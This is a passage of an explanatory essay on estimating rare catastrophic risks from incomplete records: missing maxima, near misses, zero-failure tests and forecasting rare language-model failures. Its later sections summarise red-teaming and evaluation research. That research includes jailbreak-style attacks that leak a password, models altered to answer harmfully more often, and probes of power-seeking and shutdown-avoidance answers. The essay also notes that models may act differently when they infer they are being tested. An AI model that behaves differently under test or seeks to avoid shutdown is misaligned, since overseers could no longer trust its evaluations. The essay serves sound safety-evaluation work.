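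The error can also change what an analyst concludes about average harm. If ξ is 0.61, losses above the threshold average 1/(1 − 0.61), or about 2.6, times the threshold. If ξ is 1 or more, the average is infinite. Real losses are finite, so in that case the average depends almost entirely on the size of the worst possible loss, which may not be clear from the log.

### What the Hill plot can reveal

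To choose k, analysts draw a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every possible k, and look for a stretch where the line is roughly level. With complete heavy-tailed data, the line is jagged but usually has such a stretch. When Zou and colleagues removed the top 100 of 1,000 simulated values, the line became smooth and kept rising.

As k grows, the estimate rises because the missing values make up a smaller share of the tail. When 100 values are missing and the true ξ is 2, the formula gives an average estimate of 0.38 for k = 50, 0.61 for k = 100 and 1.20 for k = 400. Zou and colleagues fit this curve to the plot to estimate both ξ and the number of missing values.

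An analyst can check an estimate of how many top values are missing by deleting more of the largest remaining values and seeing whether the estimate rises by the number deleted. Zou and colleagues did this with follower counts on Google+, a former social network. They estimated that about 150 of the largest counts were missing, and after they deleted another 400, the estimate was about 550. But Xu and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later estimated that 672 counts were missing and that ξ was about 3.5, while the earlier analysis implied a ξ of 1.7 to 2. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, errors in the estimated number missing and in the estimated ξ were strongly correlated (above 0.8), so a mistake about how many values are missing also distorts the estimate of the tail.

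The estimated number is also meaningful only if the power law continues beyond the data. Zou and colleagues studied 125 earthquakes that each killed at least 1,000 people between 1900 and 2014, and estimated that 15–20 of the deadliest were missing. Historians are unlikely to have overlooked that many earthquakes worse than any on the list, so death tolls probably stop following the power law near the top. Zou and colleagues mention physical limits on earthquakes and better rescue techniques as possible reasons. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens (2016), in *Fitting tails affected by truncation*, likewise note that a tail can end early because of physics or because of the measuring process, as when flooding disrupts readings of a river's flow. An analyst needs outside knowledge to tell whether the large values absent from the plot ever occurred.

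If the missing values are scattered among the recorded ones, the plot may not show that any are missing. Xu and colleagues simulated 5,000 values with a ξ of 1 and removed 50 at random from the largest 100. Their method estimated that almost none were missing and that ξ was 0.77. With that estimate, the chance of exceeding a threshold a thousandfold appears to be 1 in 7,500 instead of 1 in 1,000.

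In *Estimation of tail parameters with missing largest observations*, Beirlant, Bladt and colleagues (2023) delete the recorded values near the top as well, so that all the values above a certain point are missing. They delete more and more values and plot the estimated number missing against the number deleted. Once the deletions cover the damaged region, the line should rise by one for each value deleted, though the user has to judge where it becomes straight. In two simulations with 50 missing values, the method estimated 78 and 64. They also offer an estimator for scattered missing values, and apply their methods to data from a diamond mine where they expect large stones to be missing.

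Kang and Owada's estimator instead uses pairs or larger groups of points that lie close together. These groups occur closer to the center of the distribution than the most extreme points do, so losing those points affects the estimate less. The estimate still depends on the assumption that the tail further out follows the same law as the region where the groups occur.

Neither remedy works if the chance of losing a record rises smoothly with severity. Suppose ξ is 2 and each fourfold increase in severity halves the chance that the recorder survives. The recorded values then follow another exact power law, with a ξ of 1. The Hill plot is level, the estimated number of missing values is zero, and the chance of a thousandfold exceedance appears to be 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 32. In Rubin's terms, the values are missing not at random, and a world with a ξ of 1 and perfect recorders would produce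 the same log.

### Incomplete yearly maxima

A gauge that was out of order for part of a year may have missed that year's highest reading, so the recorded maximum can be too low but not too high. Many analysts ignore this problem or discard years with too many gaps.

Simpson and Northrop correct for missing readings by raising G to a power. If a gauge recorded n_i of a year's n readings, the chance that the recorded maximum stays below z is G(z)^(n_i/n). For example, if the true maximum has an 81% chance of staying below some level and the gauge worked on half the days, the recorded maximum has a 90% chance of staying below it, since the square root of 0.81 is 0.9. This correction lets an analyst keep the incomplete years without adding parameters.

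In one example, Simpson and Northrop simulated 50 years of readings, 365 per year, from an exponential distribution and then deleted half of them at random. The last column of the table follows from their fitted parameters.

| Data | μ | σ | ξ | 100-year return level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readings | 5.87 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 11.4 |
| Half deleted, no correction | 5.12 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 10.3 |
| Half deleted, corrected | 5.69 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 11.4 |

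The corrected return level is almost exactly what the full data would have given. Both are too high, since the exact answer for this distribution is 10.5. Even with 50 complete years, the estimate of ξ was 0.15 by chance, when the limiting value is zero. In this sample, the uncorrected return level happened to be closer to the truth. But over 10,000 simulations with exponential data and about 10% of readings missing, the uncorrected return levels were too low on average, while the corrected ones closely matched those from complete data.

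Ozone readings from Plymouth, in England, show how much missing days in just two years can change an estimate of extremes. The record covers 27 years, but the monitor logged only 105 days in 2001 and 50 in 2006. Ignoring the gaps gives a ξ of −0.28 and a 100-year level of 192 micrograms per cubic metre. Correcting for them gives a ξ of 0.00 and a level of 216. A negative ξ implies an upper limit, about 218 in the uncorrected model. Someone who ignored the gaps would therefore think a level of 216 nearly impossible, though under the corrected model it occurs about once a century.

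All this assumes that the gaps are unrelated to the size of the readings. Simpson and Northrop acknowledge that fast water can damage river gauges and that their method does not account for this. Suppose a gauge works on 364 days of the year and fails on the day of the flood. The correction raises G to the power 364/365, which changes almost nothing, even though the record has lost the year's highest reading. When floods cause the gaps, the number of missing days is a poor guide to the error in the estimate.

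McVittie and Murphy (2025), in *Estimating Extreme Wave Surges in the Presence of Missing Data*, treat the maximum of an incomplete block as right-censored, like the peak of the 2025 flood at Hunt, Texas. Whatever caused the gap, the true maximum is at least as high as the recorded one, but estimating how much higher it was still requires the fitted tail or outside evidence.

### Old floods known only by a mark

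Floods that happened before there was a gauge can also improve the estimate, even if nobody measured them. Suppose a town has 50 years of gauge readings, none of which reached the church step. For the 150 years before that, the parish book notes every flood that did reach the step, and there were two. An analyst knows that the maximum exceeded the step's height, c, in two of those years and stayed below it in the other 148. The likelihood, which measures how well a candidate GEV curve fits, is then:

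likelihood = (product of the densities of the 50 gauged maxima) × (1 − G(c))² × G(c)^148

Suppose two curves fit the gauge readings equally well, but the one with the heavier tail gives a 4% chance per year of a flood reaching the step, and the other gives 1%. Over 150 years, the first predicts six such floods and the second predicts 1.5. The probability of exactly two, the number in the parish book, is about 4% under the first curve and 25% under the second. The book therefore favours the lighter tail by about six to one, even though it doesn't give the height of any flood.

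The 148 quiet years matter as much as the two floods. Adding only the two floods to the gauge record would give two floods in 52 years, or 3.8% a year, but the full history has two in 200, or 1%. This mistake is easy to make because people tend to remember floods and forget the years without them.

The estimate assumes that the parish noted every flood that reached the step and that the river behaved the same way throughout. Building a dam or clearing a forest would break the second assumption. The first fails in the worst case. If a flood swept away the church and its book, and the survivors began a new book without mentioning it, the analyst would count those years as quiet. If the flood destroyed the town for good, there would be no book, and nobody would include the town in a study of old floods.

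### Crash rates from near misses

Road engineers often have to judge how dangerous a junction is from only a handful of crashes, but near misses are common. A standard measure of a near miss is time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. The analyst takes the shortest time to collision in each near miss, fits a generalised Pareto curve to the most dangerous cases, and extends the curve to zero seconds, which is a crash, to estimate how likely crashes are. Time to collision is a risk score, a continuous measure of how close a case came to failure. Researchers use other risk scores to forecast rare failures of language models.

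Suppose cameras at a junction record 10,400 cases a year in which the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, and the fitted scale is 0.3 seconds. The curve predicts about 70 crashes a year if the shape parameter ξ is 0, about 10 if it is −0.1, and none if it is −0.2, because the curve then ends at exactly zero seconds. A small error in ξ can therefore make a dangerous junction look safe.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested the approach at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. They simulated the near misses instead of observing them because planners want to assess junctions before they are built. The simulated drivers came from a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic in 19 countries. They simulated the morning rush hour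 five times at each junction and compared the predictions with police records for 2021–2023. The table shows four of the five junctions.

| Junction | Actual crashes per year (95% interval) | Predicted, average of five fits | Predicted, one fit to pooled data | Crashes counted directly in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 (0.21–2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 (0.08–2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
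| d | 2.67 (1.15–5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| e | 0.33 (0.01–1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

When the team fitted a curve to each simulated hour and averaged the five predictions, the estimates for all five junctions fell within the 95% intervals. When they pooled the hours and fitted one curve, the estimates for three junctions did. Counting the simulated crashes never gave an estimate within the interval. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model's training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes, so it learned how drivers get into and out of dangerous situations but not how they crash. In this case, extrapolating from realistic near misses worked much better than counting simulated crashes.

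The test is weak, however. The five junctions had only 17 crashes between them in three years, so the intervals are wide enough that a guess of 1.2 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five. Getting the order of magnitude right is still notable, because nobody could have made that guess without crash records. But at junction b, the same near misses gave either 1.79 crashes a year or 0.01, depending on how the team combined them. The calculation also treats all 8,760 hours of the year as weekday rush hours, which should make the predictions too high, so some of the agreement may come from errors that cancel out.

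Near misses also have to be realistic. When a standard rule-based traffic model on its default settings replaced the machine-learning model, every prediction was zero or invalid. Earlier researchers got useful predictions from the same rules after tuning them to recorded traffic at the junctions they studied.

Other studies have used near misses observed on real roads. *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* measures the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. Its estimates had a promising relationship with actual crash counts but varied widely because the observation period was too short. A simulation suggested that a few weeks of observation would give confidence intervals comparable to those from conventional crash data. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* applies the same measure to 4,189 lane changes. Researchers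 can check such predictions against police records of crashes, but there are no records of a catastrophe that has never happened, so the argument for a prediction about one depends entirely on its premises.

### From near miss to catastrophe

The argument has four premises:

1. One severity scale: the near misses and the catastrophe are points on the same scale.
2. One mechanism: whatever makes some near misses worse than others would, if it went further, cause the catastrophe.
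3. A stable process: the system will keep running under the conditions that produced the log.
4. The tail already reached: the threshold is high enough for the generalised Pareto curve to hold from there up to the catastrophe.

If all four assumptions are true, an analyst can extend the fitted curve to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never been recorded. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) explicitly states the assumption about scale for roads, treating collisions as the most extreme traffic conflicts.

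A single scale can measure how close a crash was without measuring how much harm it would have done. Time to collision is the same for two cars half a second from impact whether they are moving at walking pace or at 70 miles per hour. The Leeds predictions cover crashes of every severity, including those that only damaged a car, so they don't show how often someone would die. Engineers can add a second measure, such as speed, and model the two together. Liu and colleagues say that predicting severe crashes separately would require this and more crash records than they had. This approach works when people know what makes a crash severe, but it helps little with a harm that nobody has thought to measure.

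The assumption of one mechanism is harder to defend. Alert drivers brake when they get too close, so most near misses show how alert drivers recover. A driver who has fallen asleep may crash without having any near misses first. Suppose the near misses at a junction correctly predict one crash a year among alert drivers, and sleeping drivers cause another five. The analyst will then predict one crash a year when there are six, however many near misses they observe. Engineers with crash records can catch this error by analysing each type of crash separately and comparing the results. They can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no records of it to compare.

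In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) gives an extreme example, a toy model of an AI system with a control parameter, such as the amount of computing power or the strength of an attack on the system. The loss is zero while the parameter stays below a critical value and jumps to a large amount above it. A log made below that value contains only zeros, so it has no smaller losses from which to estimate the large one.

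Perrier proposes watching the parameter instead of the losses, since under the model's assumptions the chance of a very large loss is close to the chance of crossing the critical value. Suppose a parameter sometimes rises above 80, and the amounts by which it exceeds 80 follow an exponential distribution with a scale of 5. If the critical value is 100, 1.8% of those exceedances will cross it. If it is 90, 13.5% will. Engineers can estimate the distribution from the log, but they also have to know which parameter matters and where the jump is. They may know this from theory or from testing a part until it breaks. If they have never seen the jump and have no theory that predicts it, this approach fails too.

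Supervisors can break the assumption of a stable process. Suppose a supervisor halts every robot that comes within half a metre of a wall. The closest approaches in the log then cluster at half a metre, and the fitted curve is likely to have a negative ξ and a limit near that distance. The curve implies that a collision is impossible, which may be true while the supervisor is there. But if an engineer removes the supervisor because of this estimate, the process that produced the data changes and the estimate might no longer hold.

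One option is to treat the halted runs as right-censored. Xu and colleagues describe this approach for heavy tails, but like the Kaplan–Meier estimator, it assumes independent censoring. A skilled supervisor violates that assumption by halting the runs most likely to end badly. If the supervisor never lets a robot come closer than half a metre, the curve below that distance is entirely extrapolated.

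Analysts also have difficulty knowing whether the data have reached the tail. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes the underlying assumption that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. Analysts can partly check this by raising the threshold and seeing whether the estimated shape stays the same, as Liu and colleagues did, but the check covers only the range of the data. If one run in 10,000 follows a different distribution with a much heavier tail, a log of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no such runs, and it could then pass every check.

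An analyst can report a range. For Plymouth's ozone, the 95% interval around the corrected 100-year level of 216 runs from 181 to 370. This interval allows for uncertainty in μ, σ and ξ but assumes the curve is of the right kind, and it becomes less useful the further the catastrophe lies beyond the data. An analyst could also try several values of ξ, as others do with the dependence between stops and failures, and see whether the decision changes. At the junction with 10,400 near misses, ξ values of −0.2, −0.1 and 0 gave estimates of zero, 10 and 70 crashes a year. If one crash a year would be too many, both higher values justify rebuilding the junction, so the planners only have to decide whether they have good reason to believe in the ceiling that −0.2 implies.

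## What tests without a failure can show

Near misses are useful only if somebody measured them. Many teams have only a count of tests without a failure. That count still limits how high the failure rate can be, as long as a failure would have appeared in the record.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot has moved 30,000 parcels without damaging any. If each move has the same chance p of causing damage, independently of the others, the chance of n clean moves in a row is (1 − p)^n. The analyst looks for the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

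(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 30,000 moves it gives an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean record this long would occur less than 5% of the time.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites 1 failure in 10,000 items as a threshold for using object-handling robots on a large scale, so 30,000 moves without a failure would be just enough to show that a robot meets it. For aircraft, the paper cites a threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours. Showing that by the same method would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

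For other confidence levels, the 3 becomes −ln(1 − confidence), which is 4.6 for 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* notes that the choice of level can matter in a small study. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance favours the rule for side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. But if 3,000 patients took the drug in trials, the rule gives a figure of 1 in 1,000 even though the effect may be far rarer.

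*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests of language models. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that gives no harmful answer to any of them has a harm rate of at most 0.57%, or 1 in 174, on prompts of that kind. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would give no harmful answers on the test 59% of the time.

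A developer who publishes only "0%" doesn't give readers enough information to calculate a limit on the failure rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that without the number of tests and the rounding rule, 0% does not establish that there were no failures. For example, one failure in 300 tests is 0% when rounded to the nearest whole percent.

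### What counts as a trial

The n in the formula is the number of independent trials, which can be much smaller than the number of prompts. Test writers often write many variations of one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the limit would rise from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur describes this as an approximation.

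The same problem affects red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different expert.

The limit also applies only to situations like those tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. The real queries were ordinary ones, so this doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks, which deployed models also receive. For robots and cars, He and colleagues warn that a simulator can underestimate risk because it differs from the real machine and its surroundings.

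### When a failure may not reach the log

The rule of three assumes that the log would contain any failure that happened. Let q be the chance that it would. A trial then adds a failure to the log with probability pq, so the rule limits pq instead of p:

pq ≤ 3/n, and therefore p ≤ 3/(nq)

| Chance that a failure reaches the log (q) | Upper limit on the failure rate after 30,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
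| 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 |
| 0 | None |

In the thousand runs, the log recorded 10 of the 200 destructions that would have happened without a supervisor, so q was 0.05. A team can make up for a low q by running more trials. At q = 0.1, it would need 300,000 clean trials to bring the upper bound on the failure rate back to 1 in 10,000. At q = 0, no number of trials is enough, because a system that always fails would leave the same clean log as one that never fails.

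The team can't estimate q from a clean log, since the log contains no failures to count. It has to measure q separately, for instance by destroying some machines on purpose. If ten out of ten recorders survived, the same reasoning would put q at 0.74 or more, since 0.74 to the tenth power is about 5%. The machines would have to be destroyed in the way the team fears, because a recorder that survives ten falls from a shelf may not survive a fire.

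Medical reviewers face a milder form of the problem. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Most tests of complex systems turn up failures, which developers fix, so the remaining worry is kinds of failure that have not yet appeared. To estimate the chance that the next trial will show a new kind, Alan Turing and I. J. Good divided the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 3,000 test sessions revealed 60 kinds of failure that occurred once each, the chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 2%. A kind seen once was new when it appeared, so many such kinds mean that new ones are still appearing often.

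*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper limit that a developer can check after every session. If a developer repeatedly checks an ordinary 95% limit and stops as soon as it looks low enough, the limit will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because the developer will sometimes stop on a lucky streak. The paper's method gives a sequence of limits with at least a 95% chance that all of them are correct.

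One team used about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, containing 538 kinds of failure, to test a method for putting an upper limit on the chance of a new kind. When every session had a correct label, the team needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that this chance was below 10%. When a cheap but fallible judge labelled most sessions, the team needed only 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions.

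The version with the cheap judge requires every true failure to have some chance of a proper check. Otherwise the judge could consistently miss one kind of failure, making q zero for that kind. The method also counts all new kinds of failure equally, so a 1% chance of a new failure could mean a 1% chance of a spelling mistake or of a deleted database.

### Starting from a prior belief

The 95% in the rule of three is how often the method gives a correct upper bound on the failure rate. To find the probability that this particular robot is safe, an analyst needs a prior, which is a set of probabilities assigned to the possible failure rates before the tests.

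If every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2), and the rate has a 95% probability of being below about 3/n, which matches the rule of three. Another common prior gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, and lowers the limit to about 1.9/n, or 1 in 16,000 after 30,000 trials.

Priors based on specific worries make more difference. Suppose engineers think that the robot either has a design flaw, in which case it fails once in 10,000 moves, or has no flaw and fails once in a million. After 30,000 clean moves, the probability of a flaw depends on the prior and on q:

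| Probability of a flaw before the tests | After, q = 1 | After, q = 0.1 | After, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 8% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 43% | 50% |
| 90% | 32% | 87% | 90% |

For example, a flawed robot has a 5% chance of making 30,000 clean moves if q is 1, and a sound robot has a 97% chance. The clean record therefore divides the odds of a flaw by about 19, whatever those odds were. If q is 0, the record doesn't change the engineers' prior.

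Kaur uses the same kind of ratio to compare tests. Suppose a harmful model has a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable one has half that. A clean result on 520 prompts then divides the odds that the model is harmful by only 1.3. One failed attempt by a red team that would break 90% of harmful models but only 10% of acceptable ones divides the odds by nine. If the team would break 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 1.5. To learn the 90% figure, the developer has to try the red team on a model already known to be harmful, which serves the same purpose as destroying a machine to check that its recorder works.

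Safety engineers who distrust any single prior can instead state a few beliefs, such as how likely it is that the software has no faults, and use the least favourable prior that fits them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that for some starting beliefs, no amount of failure-free operation after a single failure can restore the required confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the approach to tests that may not be independent. In the least favourable case, unsafe software tends to pass all its tests together, so a long clean record is weaker evidence than it seems.

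### Measuring how close each test came

Language models can have near misses too. Two prompts may both produce a harmless answer, even though the model would answer the first harmfully once in 100 attempts and the second once in a billion. The difference matters when a model handles billions of queries. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent at that scale.

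Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast failures from such near misses at the AI company Anthropic. Their risk score starts from the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a single answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
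2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back to probabilities.

Suppose 1 test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.01. For simplicity, the line in this example goes through just these two points.

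| How rare the query is | p | −ln p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.001 | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01 | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.046 | 3.07 | −1.12 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.13 | 2.05 | −0.72 |

The score rises by 0.41 each time the queries become ten times rarer. If a developer had sent 1,000 such queries once each, they would probably have seen no failures, and the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.3% on the average failure rate. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will probably produce the behaviour about one time in eight.

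With the double logarithm, the forecast for p approaches 1 without reaching it. With a single logarithm, the straight line would multiply p by ten at each step and give 0.1, then 1, then 10, which is impossible for a probability. Extreme value theory predicts a straight line when the tail's shape parameter is zero. Jones and colleagues chose that shape partly because similar relationships appear when developers train language models on more data.

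The same line can be used to forecast the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 types of harmful technical information. For four versions of Anthropic's Claude models, the team measured the elicitation probabilities of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the highest probability among another 10,000 to 90,000.

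The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. Increasing the number of measured queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the typical error roughly fivefold.

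Most of these tests used the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled 100 to 500 full answers to each query. The forecasts were right three times in four about whether the worst query would produce harmful information more than half the time.

The researchers also asked a model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with 100,000 different sets of background instructions. When none of the tested instructions had made the bad answer more likely than the alternative, the forecast of the bad answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. A model may act differently from how it answers such questions.

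In all these experiments, the test queries came from the same source as the queries they represented, which were at most a thousand times as numerous. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour after release.

### Why a straight line can miss the worst cases

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the error of this forecast into parts with different causes.

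The rank term arises because chance determines which queries end up in the test set. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as roughly the 1-in-1,000 score, but by chance it may be a 1-in-300 or a 1-in-5,000 score. With ten scores and the usual way of assigning ranks, this error makes forecasts too high on average. Apart from its scale, the error behaves the same way for every model.

The curvature term arises when the true scores do not follow a straight line. The forecast is too low if the scores rise faster than the line as queries become rarer, and too high if they level off.

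The occupancy term appears when deployment includes a rare type of query that the test set lacks. Suppose that 1 query in 10,000 uses a trick that works on the model 90% of the time. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, and the scores of the queries it does contain may fall on a perfect line. The forecast for 100,000 queries could then be 0.13, as in the table, but about ten of those queries would use the trick and about nine would succeed. Missing a rare type of query in this way always makes the forecast too low.

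Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic. They based the risk score on the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. The 34% rate of underestimates in the Anthropic experiments is therefore a poor guide to other kinds of prompt.

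### Training a model to fail predictably

A better forecasting method would not solve the occupancy problem if scores on common queries carry no information about scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead change the model so that its scores follow a line. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of queries at random into a small test set and a large stand-in for deployment. They use the small set to forecast the highest scores in the large one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

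Without a safeguard, a model can become more predictable by becoming more likely to fail. In one trial, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers therefore block any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a query's risk, although training can still raise some risks indirectly.

One test of the method used a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. About 1 prompt in 300 was an especially strong attack, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the method cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords not used in training, compared with less than 6-fold for training that simply reduced the risk. Both kinds of training made leaks extremely unlikely. In a second test, with a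 simulated agent that had to avoid traps, the method cut the error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training for better performance.

Results on the toxic prompts were more modest. The first attempts ruined the model's answers. A version designed to change the model as little as possible improved the forecast in 33 of 40 sets of new prompts and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 overall.

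A model trained on a risk score may also learn to lower the score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first word of an answer, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later in the answer. The researchers checked for this in about 8,000 longer answers from a model with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 and the trained model in none.

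The largest models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. More importantly, the training data included the strong attacks that the test sets lacked. The method can straighten the scores for rare types of query that the developer already knows how to produce, but not for types that nobody has thought of.

### Making rare outputs easier to find

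Estimating an elicitation probability can be hard when harmful answers are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer when the model gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each.

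To avoid drawing 10,000 answers, the team uses importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change with the same kind of weights as in off-policy evaluation:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully 10% of the time, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful and each counts as 0.001, so the estimated rate for the original model is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original model would probably have produced no harmful ones. In the experiments, importance sampling matched direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers.

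The unsafe version must be able to give every answer that the original can, so the team mixes in some of the original model's behaviour. This makes every harmful answer possible, but an unusual one that the alteration does not encourage will remain about as hard to find as before.

Staged estimation breaks a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. If one answer in ten passes a first threshold of danger, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through five thresholds, the probability of passing all five is 1 in 100,000. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that direct sampling would need about 10 million trials to measure such a probability to within 10%, while a staged method would need about 100,000. Their method learns what counts as "closer to failure" from labelled examples of failures and normal cases, so it can't start without some failures.

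*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to answers while the model is still writing them. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 partial answers look dangerous. The method copies those 10 until there are 500 and thins the others to 500, but the 500 copies together still count as 1% of the total. If 50 of the copies end harmfully and none of the others do, the estimated probability is 10% of 1%, or 1 in 1,000. Misleading early signs of danger make the estimate noisier, but it is still right on average. If no answer ends harmfully, the estimate is zero.

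An estimate of zero has the same weakness as a clean test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that methods that search for triggering inputs often returned exactly zero for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The paper proposes a staged search through a model's internal activity instead, and tests it on very small models. This method often did best when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse, an older method that tends to overestimate did better, which may suit a developer worried about catastrophes.

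All these figures also depend on which queries are used. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often prompts make models use extreme amounts of computing power, and the results varied substantially across sets of prompts as well as across models.

### Causes that the tests never touched

Suppose a warehouse robot has a fault that makes it swerve when the temperature falls below freezing, and all 30,000 test moves took place indoors, above freezing. The robot never swerved or came close to swerving. A second robot without the fault would have produced the same results and the same risk scores. A straight line would fit both robots' scores equally well, but its forecast would be right for one robot and wrong for the other.

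An analyst can include this possibility by estimating s, the share of real use that takes place under conditions missing from the tests. The failure rate under those conditions could be anything up to 100%, so the overall limit is:

failure rate ≤ (1 − s) × 3/n + s

If 1 move in 1,000 will happen in freezing weather, the upper limit on the failure rate after 30,000 indoor tests without a failure is about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times the figure from the rule of three. Ten times as many indoor tests would lower it only to about 1.01 in 1,000. It would be better for the team to test the robot in a cold store or use it only indoors.

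Both remedies require somebody to suspect that temperature matters. Developers can search for unknown causes by trying to make a system fail, but Jones and colleagues point out that developers may look in the wrong place. They can also find failures too rare to matter in practice.

Kaur notes that AI models can behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them. If a model can always distinguish a test from real use, then no test has covered the conditions of real use. In that case s is 100%, the worst possible value, and the limit on the model's failure rate stays at 100% however many tests it passes.

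## Catastrophes that would leave no one to record them

Wreckage, death registers and dispatchers' lists can fill the gaps in a log only if someone survives to read them. An event that permanently ended life on Earth would destroy all of these records and anyone who could read them. Anyone who studies Earth's past will therefore find no such event in it, however common such events are. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the geological record misleading.

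### The anthropic shadow

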